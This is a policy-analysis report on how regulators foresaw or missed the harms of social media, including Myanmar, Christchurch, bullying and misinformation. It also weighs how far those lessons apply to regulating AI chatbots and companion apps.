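In 2016 Facebook introduced Instant Articles in Myanmar, which paid publishers according to how many people read their stories on Facebook. Some of the new publishers were businesspeople who had found that false stories about Muslims earned good money. In 2015 legitimate news organizations ran six of the ten websites in Myanmar with the most engagement on Facebook, but by 2018 they ran none. Madden and his colleagues warned Facebook again in January 2017 that its system for finding and removing dangerous posts did not work.

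On 25 August 2017 Rohingya militants attacked police posts in Rakhine. The army responded by killing thousands of Rohingya, raping women and burning villages, and about 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, defended the operations in Facebook posts.

UN investigators said in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining" role in violence in Myanmar, as TIME's *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a ‘Determining’ Role in Violence* reported. Their report to the UN Human Rights Council that August recommended that prosecutors investigate senior officers for genocide, but it was more careful about the role of social media. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and its response "slow and ineffective", but asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence. Facebook had been unable to give the investigators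 figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

Facebook (2018) admitted that it had been "too slow to act". It banned 20 people and organizations, including Min Aung Hlaing, and removed 52 pages and 19 accounts that almost 12 million people followed. Some pages that looked like independent news sites were secretly spreading the Myanmar army's messages. Later that year the company found that pages about beauty and entertainment were also a cover for army propaganda. In November Warofka (2018), writing for the company in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, agreed with consultants it had hired that it had not done enough. By then 99 people were reviewing posts in Burmese.

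Warofka also reported that Facebook itself found 63 percent of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018, up from 13 percent in the last quarter of 2017. That is an improvement, but the figure leaves out hate speech that Facebook did not act on. According to Amnesty International, a leaked internal estimate found that Facebook acted on about 2 percent of all hate speech on the platform.

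How much Facebook contributed to the killing remains uncertain. Mark Farmaner, who directs Burma Campaign UK, told the news site Coconuts that it was "utter nonsense" to say that Facebook posts had fueled the violence, and blamed the government and the army. Some evidence supports him. Violence in Rakhine in 2012 had already driven about 140,000 people, mostly Rohingya, from their homes, when few people in Myanmar had Facebook, and in 2017 soldiers were carrying out a commander's orders. Amnesty International argues that Facebook's ranking and recommendations spread hatred and built public support for the army. Much of its evidence about the software dates from after the killing, such as an internal finding in 2020 that Facebook's recommendations had produced more than 70 percent of the views of a video by Wirathu. Madden also said it was hard to assess what part the News Feed's ranking had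 played.

Studies of other countries make it likely that Facebook contributed to the violence in Myanmar. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) found that when hostility to refugees rose on the Facebook page of a far-right German party, attacks on refugees rose most in towns where more people used Facebook. The link disappeared in places where the internet or Facebook was temporarily down. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that the spread of a Russian social network, VK, led to more ethnic hate crime, but only in cities where nationalism was already strong, as it was in Myanmar.

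On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. The court has no jurisdiction over companies (Solomon, 2026, *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?*). In the United States, two Rohingya women sued over Facebook's algorithms but have so far lost in the appeals court because a 1996 statute protects platforms. Meta has opposed their request for a rehearing (Law360, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

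### Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He wore a camera and broadcast the first attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. According to Facebook, fewer than 200 people watched live and none of them reported it. Facebook's software did not recognize the attack, and the first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Before that report, someone had posted a copy elsewhere. In the next 24 hours Facebook removed 1.5 million copies. Its software blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, but about 300,000 were posted before Facebook removed them. People had edited the video into hundreds of versions, partly to evade the software.

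Governments moved much faster than they had over Myanmar. Within three weeks Australia passed a law with fines of up to 10 percent of turnover for companies that failed to remove such videos quickly. In May Facebook began suspending people from live broadcasting after a single serious violation. The next day New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a voluntary agreement in which 17 countries, the European Commission and eight technology companies promised to work against terrorist content online. The companies also agreed on procedures for alerting one another during an attack.

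The response has improved since then. In May 2022 a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and broadcast the attack on Twitch, which cut off the stream within two minutes of the first shots. But viewers had saved the video, and one copy on another site received more than three million views. The gunman wrote that he was inspired by the Christchurch attacker after coming across a clip of that attacker's video.

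### Ranking the harms

From the strongest evidence that platforms made things worse to the weakest, these harms rank as follows:

1. **Spreading footage of attacks.** The companies' own counts establish this, and the Buffalo gunman's writings indicate that it helped inspire another attack.
2. **Inciting ethnic violence.** Facebook posts set off the Mandalay riots, and studies in Germany and Russia support a causal link. Nobody has measured Facebook's share of the blame for the killings of 2017.
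3. **Polarizing voters.** Some experiments on feeds found small effects and others none. Effects on a whole society could be larger, but the differences between countries make it unlikely that social media is the main cause.
4. **Changing election results.** Russia certainly interfered in 2016, but the best study found no measurable effect on votes, and it covered only Twitter.

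## Which harms were missed, and why

Officials predicted some of these harms years ahead, described others too vaguely to be useful, and missed a few. In March 2008, the same month as the FTC staff's outlook, the clinical psychologist Tanya Byron finished an inquiry for the British prime minister into children's use of the internet and video games.

Byron left illegal contact with children to the police and concentrated on lawful material and behavior, so she could cover subjects that the FTC staff could not. Her review, *Safer Children in a Digital World* (2008), explains that online bullies can be crueler because they never see the victim's face. It describes websites that promoted suicide, anorexia and hatred, and cites an experiment in which undergraduates who looked at pro-anorexia material came to think worse of themselves. It also covers companies that mined children's profiles to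 target advertising, and mentions excessive use, though mostly of video games.

By the standard used so far, Byron foresaw bullying and the misuse of personal data, and partly foresaw self-harm content and compulsive use. She expected vulnerable children to look for suicide websites, or to meet one another there. She did not expect a platform to show them suicide content they had not looked for, which was reasonable in 2008.

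### The grades side by side

For each harm, the table shows the best grade that any document of a given kind received, because the aim is to learn whether that kind of exercise could catch the harm at all. Officials therefore look better than they would if judged by a typical document. "Not graded" means the harm was outside those documents' scope. The table leaves out the British reports of 2018 to 2020 because newspapers had reported most of the harms by then.

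| Harm | Ten-year outlooks | Expert panels | Consultations and inquiries | Privacy orders and merger approvals | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy loss | Foreseen | Foreseen | Foreseen | Foreseen | Existing laws covered it, and campaigners kept complaining |
| Bullying | Missed | Foreseen | Foreseen | Not graded | Children and charities could describe it, but it was not the FTC's job |
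| Grooming and sexual extortion | False alarm | Foreseen | Partly foreseen | Not graded | Most officials pictured meetings in person, not blackmail at a distance |
| Compulsive use and harm to mental health | Partly foreseen at best | Partly foreseen | Partly foreseen | Not graded | There was no culprit and no single injury to report |
| Self-harm content | Missed | Missed | Partly foreseen | Not graded | Byron expected children to seek it out |
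| Misinformation | Partly foreseen | Foreseen | Missed | Not graded | Most of it was lawful, so no regulator was responsible for it |
| Foreign interference and political manipulation | Partly foreseen at best | Partly foreseen | Partly foreseen | Missed | Officials treated targeting as a matter of privacy or transparency |
| Mass violence | Partly foreseen | Partly foreseen | Partly foreseen | Not graded | Governments wrote about their own countries |
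| Fraud | Foreseen | Not graded | Partly foreseen | Not graded | Fighting fraud was the FTC's main job, but it did not expect platforms to profit from scams |
| Market power | Missed | Not graded | Foreseen | Partly foreseen | Suppliers complained, while people using free apps had little reason to |

Of the 31 grades, 10 are "foreseen", 14 are some form of "partly foreseen", 6 are "missed" and 1 is a false alarm. Officials usually knew a harm was possible but did not say how a platform would cause it, or did not think it mattered much.

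Regulators best foresaw harms that one person does to another or that involve personal data. Of the 12 grades for privacy loss, bullying, grooming and fraud, 8 are "foreseen", compared with only one of the 16 for compulsive use, self-harm content, misinformation, political manipulation and mass violence. Those last five harms come more from the ranking of posts, from organized groups, or from many small effects that add up.

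### Testing the pattern

Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which requires documents to identify a mechanism. For several of these harms the mechanism involves ranking by engagement, which was still uncommon in 2008, so documents from that year were likely to lose marks. But by 2013 most Facebook users had a ranked feed, and the documents published after that did little better. The European Commission's 2016 communication came closest, and it treated filtering as something people should understand better.

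The fraud row is harder to explain. Many online fraudsters are organized and work from abroad, as the Russian propagandists did, and FTC staff described them thoroughly in 2008. The staff explained how scammers hid behind servers that investigators could not trace and split a scheme among a chain of affiliates who each performed one small task. Congress had passed a law in December 2006 that let the agency share evidence with foreign police and regulators, and the agency had signed cooperation agreements with seven countries. American officials could therefore anticipate hostile foreign organizations that were after consumers' money, but nobody at the FTC was responsible for those trying to influence votes.

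Market power doesn't fit neatly either. A platform's power over the businesses that sell through it comes from the service's design and size, yet the European Commission foresaw it because those businesses were organized and told the Commission about it. Bullying is something one user does to another, but FTC staff left it out. Byron named self-harm websites in 2008, nine years before Molly Russell died.

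A better description of the pattern may be that officials foresaw a harm when its victims knew someone had hurt them and had an office to complain to. The parent of a bullied child can complain to a school or a charity. Someone who sleeps an hour less each night, or who believes a false story, usually has nothing to report. The Rohingya and their supporters did complain to Facebook, but American and European regulators were not listening for complaints from Myanmar.

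Collingridge's account fits ranking quite well but fits bullying, privacy and grooming badly. Officials described those problems when Facebook was small and platforms were still fairly easy to change, and governments did little with that knowledge.

### Not seeing, ranking low and choosing a weak remedy

These are different failures, and better forecasting would cure only some of them.

Officials did not foresee that a recommender system might detect that a girl was depressed and show her more posts about depression, although a speaker had explained the technique at the FTC's 2006 hearings. They also did not foresee that a platform could earn billions from scam advertisements.

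In other cases, officials saw a harm but ranked it low. Misinformation, for example, ranked low in both the FTC report and the World Economic Forum's survey. Low rankings were sometimes reasonable. Byron cited a 2006 survey in which 69 percent of children said someone had bullied them, but only 7 percent said it had happened by email, text or instant message. She concluded that offline bullying was the greater problem and warned that social networks might change that.

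Frightening risks can also draw attention away from common ones. In *Do we have safer children in a digital world* (2010), a progress report for the British children's department (DCSF), Byron warned that attention to "the most terrible but least frequent risks" could skew the debate. The FTC staff's long discussion of criminals who find children offline is a good example, as is the order in which ENISA's experts put their risks.

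The remaining failure, and the most common among the harms that officials foresaw best, was to describe the problem accurately but choose a remedy that depended on the companies' goodwill. Byron wanted an independently monitored voluntary code on moderating users' posts, with commitments on how quickly companies would take material down. She reasoned, sensibly, that the internet had no single point of editorial control and that a crackdown in one country might only move a website to another. But she also observed that most of what people looked at was on a few very popular sites, which made those sites an easy target for a law, as Parliament decided 15 years later.

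Members of Parliament were more critical of the companies in 2008 but reached nearly the same conclusion. According to Out-Law News (2008), the Commons committee on culture, media and sport called the companies' own policing of content "unsatisfactory" and wanted them to screen everything before publishing it. Google had told the committee that YouTube received 10 hours of video every minute. The committee proposed an industry self-regulatory body to make companies take control of what they published, a very ambitious duty for a body with few means of enforcing it. The UK government also published good practice guidance for social networks that warned of harmful contact with children.

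American regulators relied on notices and audits. In their revised principles for advertising based on people's online behavior, FTC staff said that a prominent notice and a chance to opt out might be enough when a company changed how it would use data in future. In 2012 the agency settled with Myspace, which it accused of giving advertisers access to users' personal information after promising not to. vLex's *Federal Government Targets Privacy Violations By Social Media Companies* reports that Myspace had to set up a privacy program and undergo independent assessments for 20 years. The FTC had announced almost the same terms for Facebook the previous November, so it repeated the remedy before anyone could know whether it worked, and it did not work for Facebook.

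In 2018 the NSPCC was still asking for a statutory code backed by a regulator, according to The Knowledge Exchange Blog's *Ten years on from Byron are children any safer online* (2018). Byron also said the online world moved too fast for government to delay.

### Where the blind spots came from

Researchers offer several explanations for why regulators missed harms. In *On moving fast and breaking things.. again*, Napoli and Adi (2025) blame officials' habit of putting innovation first, the limits of self-regulation, and the lack of a regulator dedicated to social media. Others add the influence of invited stakeholders, and parliamentary inquiries have repeatedly complained of missing evidence. Each explanation fits only some rows of the table.

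An agency's powers affect what its staff look for. FTC staff wrote about fraud and paid endorsements, while Byron, whose terms of reference covered lawful material, wrote about suicide websites. The British reports of 2018 to 2020 followed the same pattern. *The Emergence of Platform Regulation in the UK* found that all eight drew on data protection and competition law, which existing regulators already enforced. Ofcom, which hoped for new powers, avoided concrete proposals that might have compromised its future role.

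The nine most frequently mentioned agencies employed fewer than 3,000 people across all their duties, so their narrow attention was partly due to limited staff. Their legal remits cannot be the whole explanation. The World Economic Forum was not bound by a legal remit, yet its editors left ranking out of their account of digital wildfires. The ETICA team was also free to choose any technology, and it chose quantum computing over social networks.

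**Invited stakeholders.** Officials choose whom to invite and what to discuss. The FTC's *Interactive Features*, a summary of the 2006 hearings, lists one panel on what user-generated content meant "for Consumers and Marketers" and another on the benefits to consumers of an instant information culture. None of the listed panels had a title about harm. Stakeholders can also change how officials define a problem. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that groups taking part in risk management shape it to suit their own interests and ideologies. Oleart and Bouza García similarly argue, in *From self to co-regulation in the EU's approach to disinformation*, that technology companies' lobbyists helped persuade the EU to regulate disinformation in partnership with the platforms.

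But invited speakers also gave some of the best warnings in the record, such as danah boyd's and B. J. Fogg's at the FTC's hearings. The agency's staff left those two warnings out of their report.

**Missing company data.** In *Impact of social media and screen-use on young people's health* (2019), the UK Commons science committee asked ministers to commission urgent research into who was at risk of harm online and why. Byron had asked for a rolling research program 11 years earlier. *Children's Wellbeing Online*, a survey for the British technology department, is part of a project to build a robust evidence base on children's use of social media, as ministers consider banning it for under-16s.

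In some cases companies held the crucial facts, such as what Instagram showed to depressed teenagers or how much Meta earned from suspicious advertisers. In others, outsiders had enough evidence, such as the college health surveys from Facebook's first years. The FTC could compel Facebook to hand over documents about Instagram, but it still allowed the acquisition. More data would have helped most with self-harm content and fraud, and least with mergers.

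**Faith in self-regulation and innovation.** This belief explains why remedies were weak better than it explains why regulators missed harms. It also lasted a long time. *The limits of internet self-regulation* (2024) traces the EU's treatment of internet intermediaries from a directive of 2000 to the Digital Services Act of 2022. Some of the caution was justified. American officials could not order platforms to remove lawful posts, because the Constitution protects speech, and a heavy rule written for MySpace in 2006 might have hindered the next small company.

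A voluntary code is the kind of choice Collingridge recommended, because a government can easily drop it if it fails. This approach requires someone to check whether the code works and change course if it doesn't. The European Commission did check its Safer Social Networking Principles, but it responded to poor results with another voluntary scheme, which is harder to defend than its original decision.

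### Warnings from outside government

Some scholars warned about online politics well before 2016. Their warnings, and how readers saw them at the time, deserve the same scrutiny as the official documents.

Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, argued in *The Net Delusion* (2011) that the internet might serve dictators at least as well as dissidents. He asked what would happen if the internet turned out to "undermine representative democracy, promote mob mentality, erode privacy" (quoted in Beckett, 2011). He described how the Russian government, which censored the internet relatively little, recruited popular online figures to spread entertainment and aggressive nationalism. He also mentioned text messages that spread ethnic hatred in Africa.

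Internet Governance Project's *What is Evgeny Morozov trying to prove* (2011), a hostile review, called his basic point "trivial" because any sentient user already knew that the internet would contain bullying, propaganda, rumor, fraud and ethnic conflict. That list covers about half of the table above, which shows how easy these harms were to name in 2011. The reviewer's main complaint was that Morozov told alarming stories without saying who should regulate what, and that such stories help governments that want to censor.

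The political scientist Henry Farrell thought *The Net Delusion* was half right. His review appeared on 10 February 2011, the day before protesters who had organized partly on Facebook forced Egypt's president to resign. Farrell (2011) dismissed as "fantasy" the idea that dictatorships could use personal data to predict who would become a dissident, arguing that the technology could never be accurate enough. In 2018, Human Rights Watch reported that police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang were using software to pick people out for investigation from pooled personal data. Farrell may have been right about the accuracy, but police who are willing to detain innocent people can still use inaccurate predictions.

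*Engineering the public* (2014), by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, describes the mechanism more precisely. Political campaigns and platforms could combine large amounts of data on individuals with computer models of their behavior, use behavioral science to choose a message, and run live experiments to see what worked. This would shift power to whoever owned the data or the platform. In a blog post, *Facebook and Engineering the Public*, she urged academics not to greet these developments "with a shrug". Fogg had told the FTC something similar eight years earlier.

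In *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* (The New Republic, June 2014), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain built on Facebook's 2010 experiment with reminders to vote. He imagined Mark Zuckerberg sending the reminders only to people likely to support the candidate Zuckerberg preferred. Facebook could guess users' politics from what they had liked, and its terms arguably allowed this. Those who received no reminder would never know. Zittrain called this "digital gerrymandering". He told the Boston radio station WBUR (2014) that he would rather act when it was too early to tell than when it was too late to do anything.

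Each of these warnings was wrong in some important respect. Morozov identified the Russian government's methods, but wrote mainly about regimes that manipulated their own citizens. Tufekci described how campaigns would target voters, but campaign advertising seems to change few votes. No one has shown that Facebook did what Zittrain feared. The interference in 2016 came from outsiders using ordinary accounts, yet Quartz's *Five subtle ways Facebook could influence the US presidential election this fall* still focused on what Facebook itself might do. The later finding that X's ranked feed moved users toward conservative positions is closer to Zittrain's concern, though it does not show that anyone intended the effect.

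A regulator in 2014 would also have had to weigh these warnings against others that had sounded just as serious but proved exaggerated, such as the fear of strangers tracking children down and Fogg's worry about video games. Zittrain himself cited the panic over subliminal messages in television advertisements, which led the Federal Communications Commission to forbid them in 1974. Researchers have since found little evidence that such messages do much to increase sales.

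So a careful official probably could not have picked the right forecast. But an official could have noticed that Fogg, Tufekci, Zittrain and a lawyer on the British policy Delphi panel all pointed out that the company decided what each person saw and no outsider could check how. Officials could have acted on that without knowing whether the culprit would turn out to be Facebook, a campaign or a foreign state. The 1974 ban suggests that regulators don't need to be sure of a danger when the precaution imposes almost no burden, and asking a platform for records is a fairly small one.

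Zittrain proposed precautions of this kind. Platforms would automatically record each time they shared personal data with another company, and would let people switch to an unpersonalized feed. These records would have shown how much data Aleksandr Kogan's app was collecting, though not that he passed it to Cambridge Analytica. But Zittrain thought a law against digital gerrymandering would be unwise, because American companies have a constitutional right to decide how they present information. He suggested that platforms take on these duties voluntarily, perhaps in return for tax breaks.

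In July 2016, four months before the American election, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute (2016) recommended more work on algorithmic manipulation originating in authoritarian countries. They added that many projects in their field interested only "a handful of specialists" and that someone should make the results accessible to policymakers.

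## Is social media a fair guide to AI?

The reasons regulators missed the harms of social media matter for AI only if the two technologies are alike in the ways that caused the trouble. Many people think they are. Leaders of both American parties are trying to deal with AI before it becomes as common as short videos (Smith, 2026, *Politicians couldn’t keep kids off social media. They’ll try again with AI*). They usually mean generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, and especially chatbots.

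The argument that social media is a fair guide to AI has four premises: chatbots have spread quickly among consumers, a few companies hold the data on how people use them, those companies earn more when people use chatbots more, and laws come late. If these conditions hid the harms of social media, they could hide the harms of AI too.

### Testing the premises

Chatbots have spread faster than social media did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook took more than four years (Vykhrest, 2025, *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*). A Pew survey found that 64 percent of American teenagers had used a chatbot and about 12 percent had turned to one for emotional support or advice (cited in Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*).

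Outsiders may find it harder to get data on chatbots than on social media platforms. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning, explains in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that outsiders can study a feed by collecting what it shows, at least for public profiles. Only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot, so researchers may have to ask users to donate theirs. Opening an account, as the European Commission's testers did on social networks, would not show what ChatGPT tells a lonely 15-year-old after six months of nightly conversation.

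The comparison with social media is weakest on revenue. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) noted that prominent AI companies leaned toward subscriptions instead of advertising. A company that charges a flat fee has less reason to prolong conversations, because longer ones use more computing power without bringing in more money. But Belli reports that OpenAI now shows advertisements in ChatGPT to some users. A companion app funded by subscriptions also benefits if its customers feel lonely without it.

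Law lags behind technology less than it used to, partly because politicians remember social media. The EU's Digital Services Act came 18 years after Facebook opened. China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. Companies have also moved faster. OpenAI introduced accounts for teenagers about four years after launching ChatGPT, while Meta introduced them on Instagram 12 years after buying it.

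American law still has old gaps, however. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the federal government keeps stretching laws written for other industries. People reach AI through search engines, browsers and app stores whose problems Congress never dealt with.

Appel also compared the two technologies on 21 features and found that they share 12, including recording what users do, learning their preferences and hiding how the software decides. Appel considers the remaining differences mostly "differences in degree". But some of the shared features, such as a quick response, have little to do with harm, so it is more useful to ask whether AI has the features that made social media harmful. A chatbot does not usually connect its users with one another, so classmates can't use it to pass around a rumor, and an extortionist can't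 use it to find a boy's friends. It does learn what each user responds to, as the systems that recommended posts to Molly Russell did. The analogy is therefore strongest for compulsive use and for material that deepens a vulnerable person's distress.

*Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) takes the analogy further, treating search engines, social media and chatbots as one family of "digital media platforms". Abiri expects personalized chatbots to create narrower echo chambers than social media did, and thinks the EU's Digital Services Act suits them better than its AI Act. The media analogy fits much of what consumers do with chatbots, such as looking things up, but it fits less well when an AI system writes software or books a flight.

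### Companion chatbots

Scholars have applied the comparison most closely to companion chatbots, AI systems designed or used for ongoing emotional or social conversation. In *Governing AI Companionship*, Wu (2026) examines which of the measures governments use on social media platforms would also work for these chatbots. Age limits and rules requiring companies to remove harmful content after a complaint could carry over, though both are only as effective as the technology for enforcing them. Wu expects lawsuits and competition law to help against addictive design and is less sure about legislation. Social media law does not cover the social power that companion companies accumulate or the effect on a society in which many people have artificial friends.

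*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) argues that regulators often treat companion apps as low-risk wellness apps, because the apps affect mental health without counting as medical devices and encourage "social-media-like dependency" without counting as social media. Some users also suffer when a company takes their companion away. A rule that switches off a companion may therefore hurt the person it is meant to protect, whereas deleting a harmful post rarely hurts the person who was reading it.

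Regulators may also repeat with AI the mistakes they made with social media. In June 2026 the British government said it would bar under-16s from social media and under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots. McStay (2026) objects in *Intimate Functionality* that teenagers overwhelmingly use ChatGPT, and treat it more as a confidant than a romantic partner. If that is right, ministers have put the wrong danger first, as FTC staff did in 2008 when they focused on predators.

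### The objection that social media's harms are overstated

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, draws the opposite lesson from the record. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* argues that the analogy assumes early regulation would have made the online world better, but people disagree about what "better" means. Some want platforms to remove more posts and others fewer. Congress has failed for years to pass a privacy law because its members disagree about the details. ITIF adds that laws have side effects, that nobody could have predicted today's platforms 20 years ago, and that regulating AI too early could badly hurt the United States in its competition with China.

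In a later ITIF report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) criticizes legislators for copying age checks, bans and time limits from social media bills into nearly 100 state bills on chatbots. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted by Huamani and Ortutay, similarly says a two-hour limit is harder to justify for a tool that teenagers also use for tutoring.

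The critics are right that the measured effects of social media on votes, polarization and average mental health are mostly small. This weakens the analogy with AI for the harms its supporters most need it to cover. The social media harms that are hardest to dispute, such as sexual extortion and the spread of footage of attacks, depend on users reaching one another. The science is most disputed on depression, the harm people most often expect chatbots to cause too.

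This does not mean governments should do less about AI. People who disagree about free speech can still agree that Facebook should have kept its privacy promises. Officials foresaw some harms early, including bullying and the misuse of personal data, so the difficulty of prediction doesn't excuse every failure. There is also direct evidence about chatbots. Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides and violent shootings establish "a clear need for effective chatbot regulations", and wants rules for conversations in which a child mentions suicide. Ambrose would also rely on parental controls and industry best practices, but the record gives little reason to trust the latter, since voluntary promises about children's settings mostly failed the European Commission's tests.

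### The objection that AI is different in kind

Other critics think social media is too mild a comparison. Vykhrest, who has worked on safety at TikTok, calls the potential harm of AI "qualitatively different", because platforms spread what people posted, while advanced AI systems generate, decide and act. Such systems could help someone attack a computer network or develop a weapon. This is a good reason not to use social media as a guide to the worst cases, but the regulators' record still matters, since a ten-year delay in finding a harm does more damage when the harm is larger.

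One difference may work in regulators' favor. Carozza and Nossel (2025) argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields platforms, probably won't protect AI companies, because chatbots produce their own words. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. But CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* notes that American software liability law is poorly defined and that private contracts and settlements decide most disputes.

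Developers can also test a model before releasing it, but this doesn't fully solve the Collingridge dilemma, because tests mostly find what the testers look for. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use. To do better, outsiders would need records of real conversations, which the companies keep.

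A tester can find out in an afternoon whether a model will explain how to make a poison, but emotional dependence takes weeks to develop. Belli points out that even under the AI Act and California's main AI safety law, the company usually chooses the test method and defines what counts as harmful behavior. Testing is better than anything regulators had in 2008, but it helps least with the slow harms they missed then.

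The objection about open-weight models is harder to answer. Their developers publish the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download it, run it and alter it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) observes that models spread cheaply once released, whereas a nuclear program needs rare materials and complex infrastructure. A court can order Meta to change every teenager's feed, but no order can change the copies of a model on thousands of private computers. Regulators who learned only from social media would expect to be able to correct mistakes later. That is still reasonable for a service such as ChatGPT, which its owner can change overnight.

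### When companies warn about their own products

Meta kept its researchers' findings about body image to itself. AI companies have been much more open, at least about the largest dangers. In May 2023 the heads of several of them, along with leading scientists, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with "pandemics and nuclear war". On the four scoring questions, the statement could get "partly foreseen" at most, because it names a harm and ranks it as high as possible but gives no mechanism.

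Some critics see such warnings as a distraction. An essay in the science magazine Undark argues that companies sacrifice far less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with immediate harms. The dispute peaked in 2023, when the White House and Downing Street were discussing extinction ahead of Britain's AI Safety Summit. *Big bang, low bar* reports that the journal *Nature* urged people that year to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

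Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public less concerned about AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 American and British participants, some people read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits, or read nothing. The items about threats to humanity made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In one experiment, people who read these items rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline and did not recur in a larger follow-up.

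The experiments do not settle what happens to regulators, because a reader can worry about two things at once more easily than an agency with 40 staff can investigate both. There is also some doubt about cause, since *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT's success may explain both the investment in AI and the alarm about it.

Researchers' choice of topics is probably better evidence. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents that the developers of seven model families published from 2022 to 2025. The documents covered hate speech, harmful content and malicious use from early on, and later included more on cyberattacks and weapons. They contained very little about addiction or about deskilling (losing an ability by leaving the work to AI). Of roughly 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, ten concerned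 mental health or cognition. A keyword search will miss some papers, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

Chalkidis and Søgaard think this happens because companies concentrate on risks that the law already covers and risks that show up in a single answer, and university researchers tend to follow the companies. They do not blame talk of extinction. Abiri sees a similar problem in legislation, arguing that developers' dramatic language encourages governments to regulate AI by measurable risk and neglect its effect on public debate. The universities' 6 percent also suggests that companies' interests are only part of the explanation.

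Some of the dangers that companies emphasized were already happening. Strauss and colleagues note that Anthropic had documented people using its model Claude for recruitment fraud and to develop malware. Facebook never gave regulators warnings like that, which explain how a harm occurs and cite an actual case. But regulators who relied on companies' warnings would probably hear about malware early and learn of users' dependence on AI only later.

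### Other precedents

Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) prefers the US Telecommunications Act of 1996 to social media as a guide to AI. Congress passed the Act as telephone, broadcasting and cable were turning into one digital business. Rather than trying to predict the technology, it told the Federal Communications Commission to look for chokepoints, such as the wires into people's homes, that established companies could use to shut out competitors. Thirty years later, the big companies have won: much of the old AT&T telephone monopoly has recombined, and a couple of companies dominate cable.

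Brookings expects the same struggle over chips, cloud computing and models, and wants an expert agency to guarantee rivals fair access before it takes up safety and consumer protection. The Act included Section 230, which did more than most laws to shape social media, although Brookings says the Act did not address the new internet.

CSIS recommends aviation as a model, where companies send anonymous incident reports to Mitre, a research organization, rather than to competitors or regulators. By contrast, many businesses joined a US government program for sharing information about cyber threats, but few shared anything useful. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, compares bans on companion chatbots for children to product recalls, which keep a product off the market until its maker fixes it. For catastrophic risks, the dominant model is nuclear governance, according to *The Nuclear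 Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

| Precedent | Discussed by | What it predicts for AI | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Appel; Napoli and Adi | Slow harms to users, found late because companies hold the data | Models that nobody can recall |
| Telecommunications Act | Brookings | A few companies control what competitors need | Harm to users of a competitive product |
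| Aviation | CSIS | Companies hide incidents unless reporting is safe for them | Harms that nobody recognizes as incidents |
| Product recalls | Bernstein | Unsafe products stay on sale until makers must prove them safe | Copies outside the maker's control |
| Nuclear technology | *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* | Rare, irreversible disasters and rivalry between states | Everyday harms, and how cheaply models spread |

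Most of these precedents can be combined, since an agency could collect incident reports and order recalls. The telecommunications and nuclear precedents are harder to reconcile, because the first supports giving many companies access to powerful models and the second supports keeping dangerous technology in few hands. Brookings allows an exception for national security and safety, and supporters of the two precedents would disagree mainly about how broad it should be.

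## How early AI rules compare with the harms that followed

Analogies can only suggest which harms AI regulators might miss. Official documents on AI from 2016 to 2021 allow a more direct test, because AI has since caused enough harm to check what officials expected. This section applies the questions used for the social media documents to four AI documents: a White House report, a House of Lords report, and the European Commission's 2020 white paper and 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The sample is selective, and some grades may still change because the oldest document is only ten years old.

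### What the White House expected in 2016

White House staff wrote the US National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) after five public workshops and 161 written comments. The report is strongest on biased decisions. It describes risk scores that some judges used in sentencing and bail hearings, and cites evidence from the news organization ProPublica that one such tool was racially biased. It also explains that a hiring model trained on a company's past decisions could favor applicants who resemble current employees.

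They also showed how bias can arise when nobody is prejudiced and the data are accurate. A program that looks for false names might learn that a first name nobody else in the data has is probably invented. People from a small ethnic minority are more likely to have a unique first name, so the program would wrongly reject more of them.

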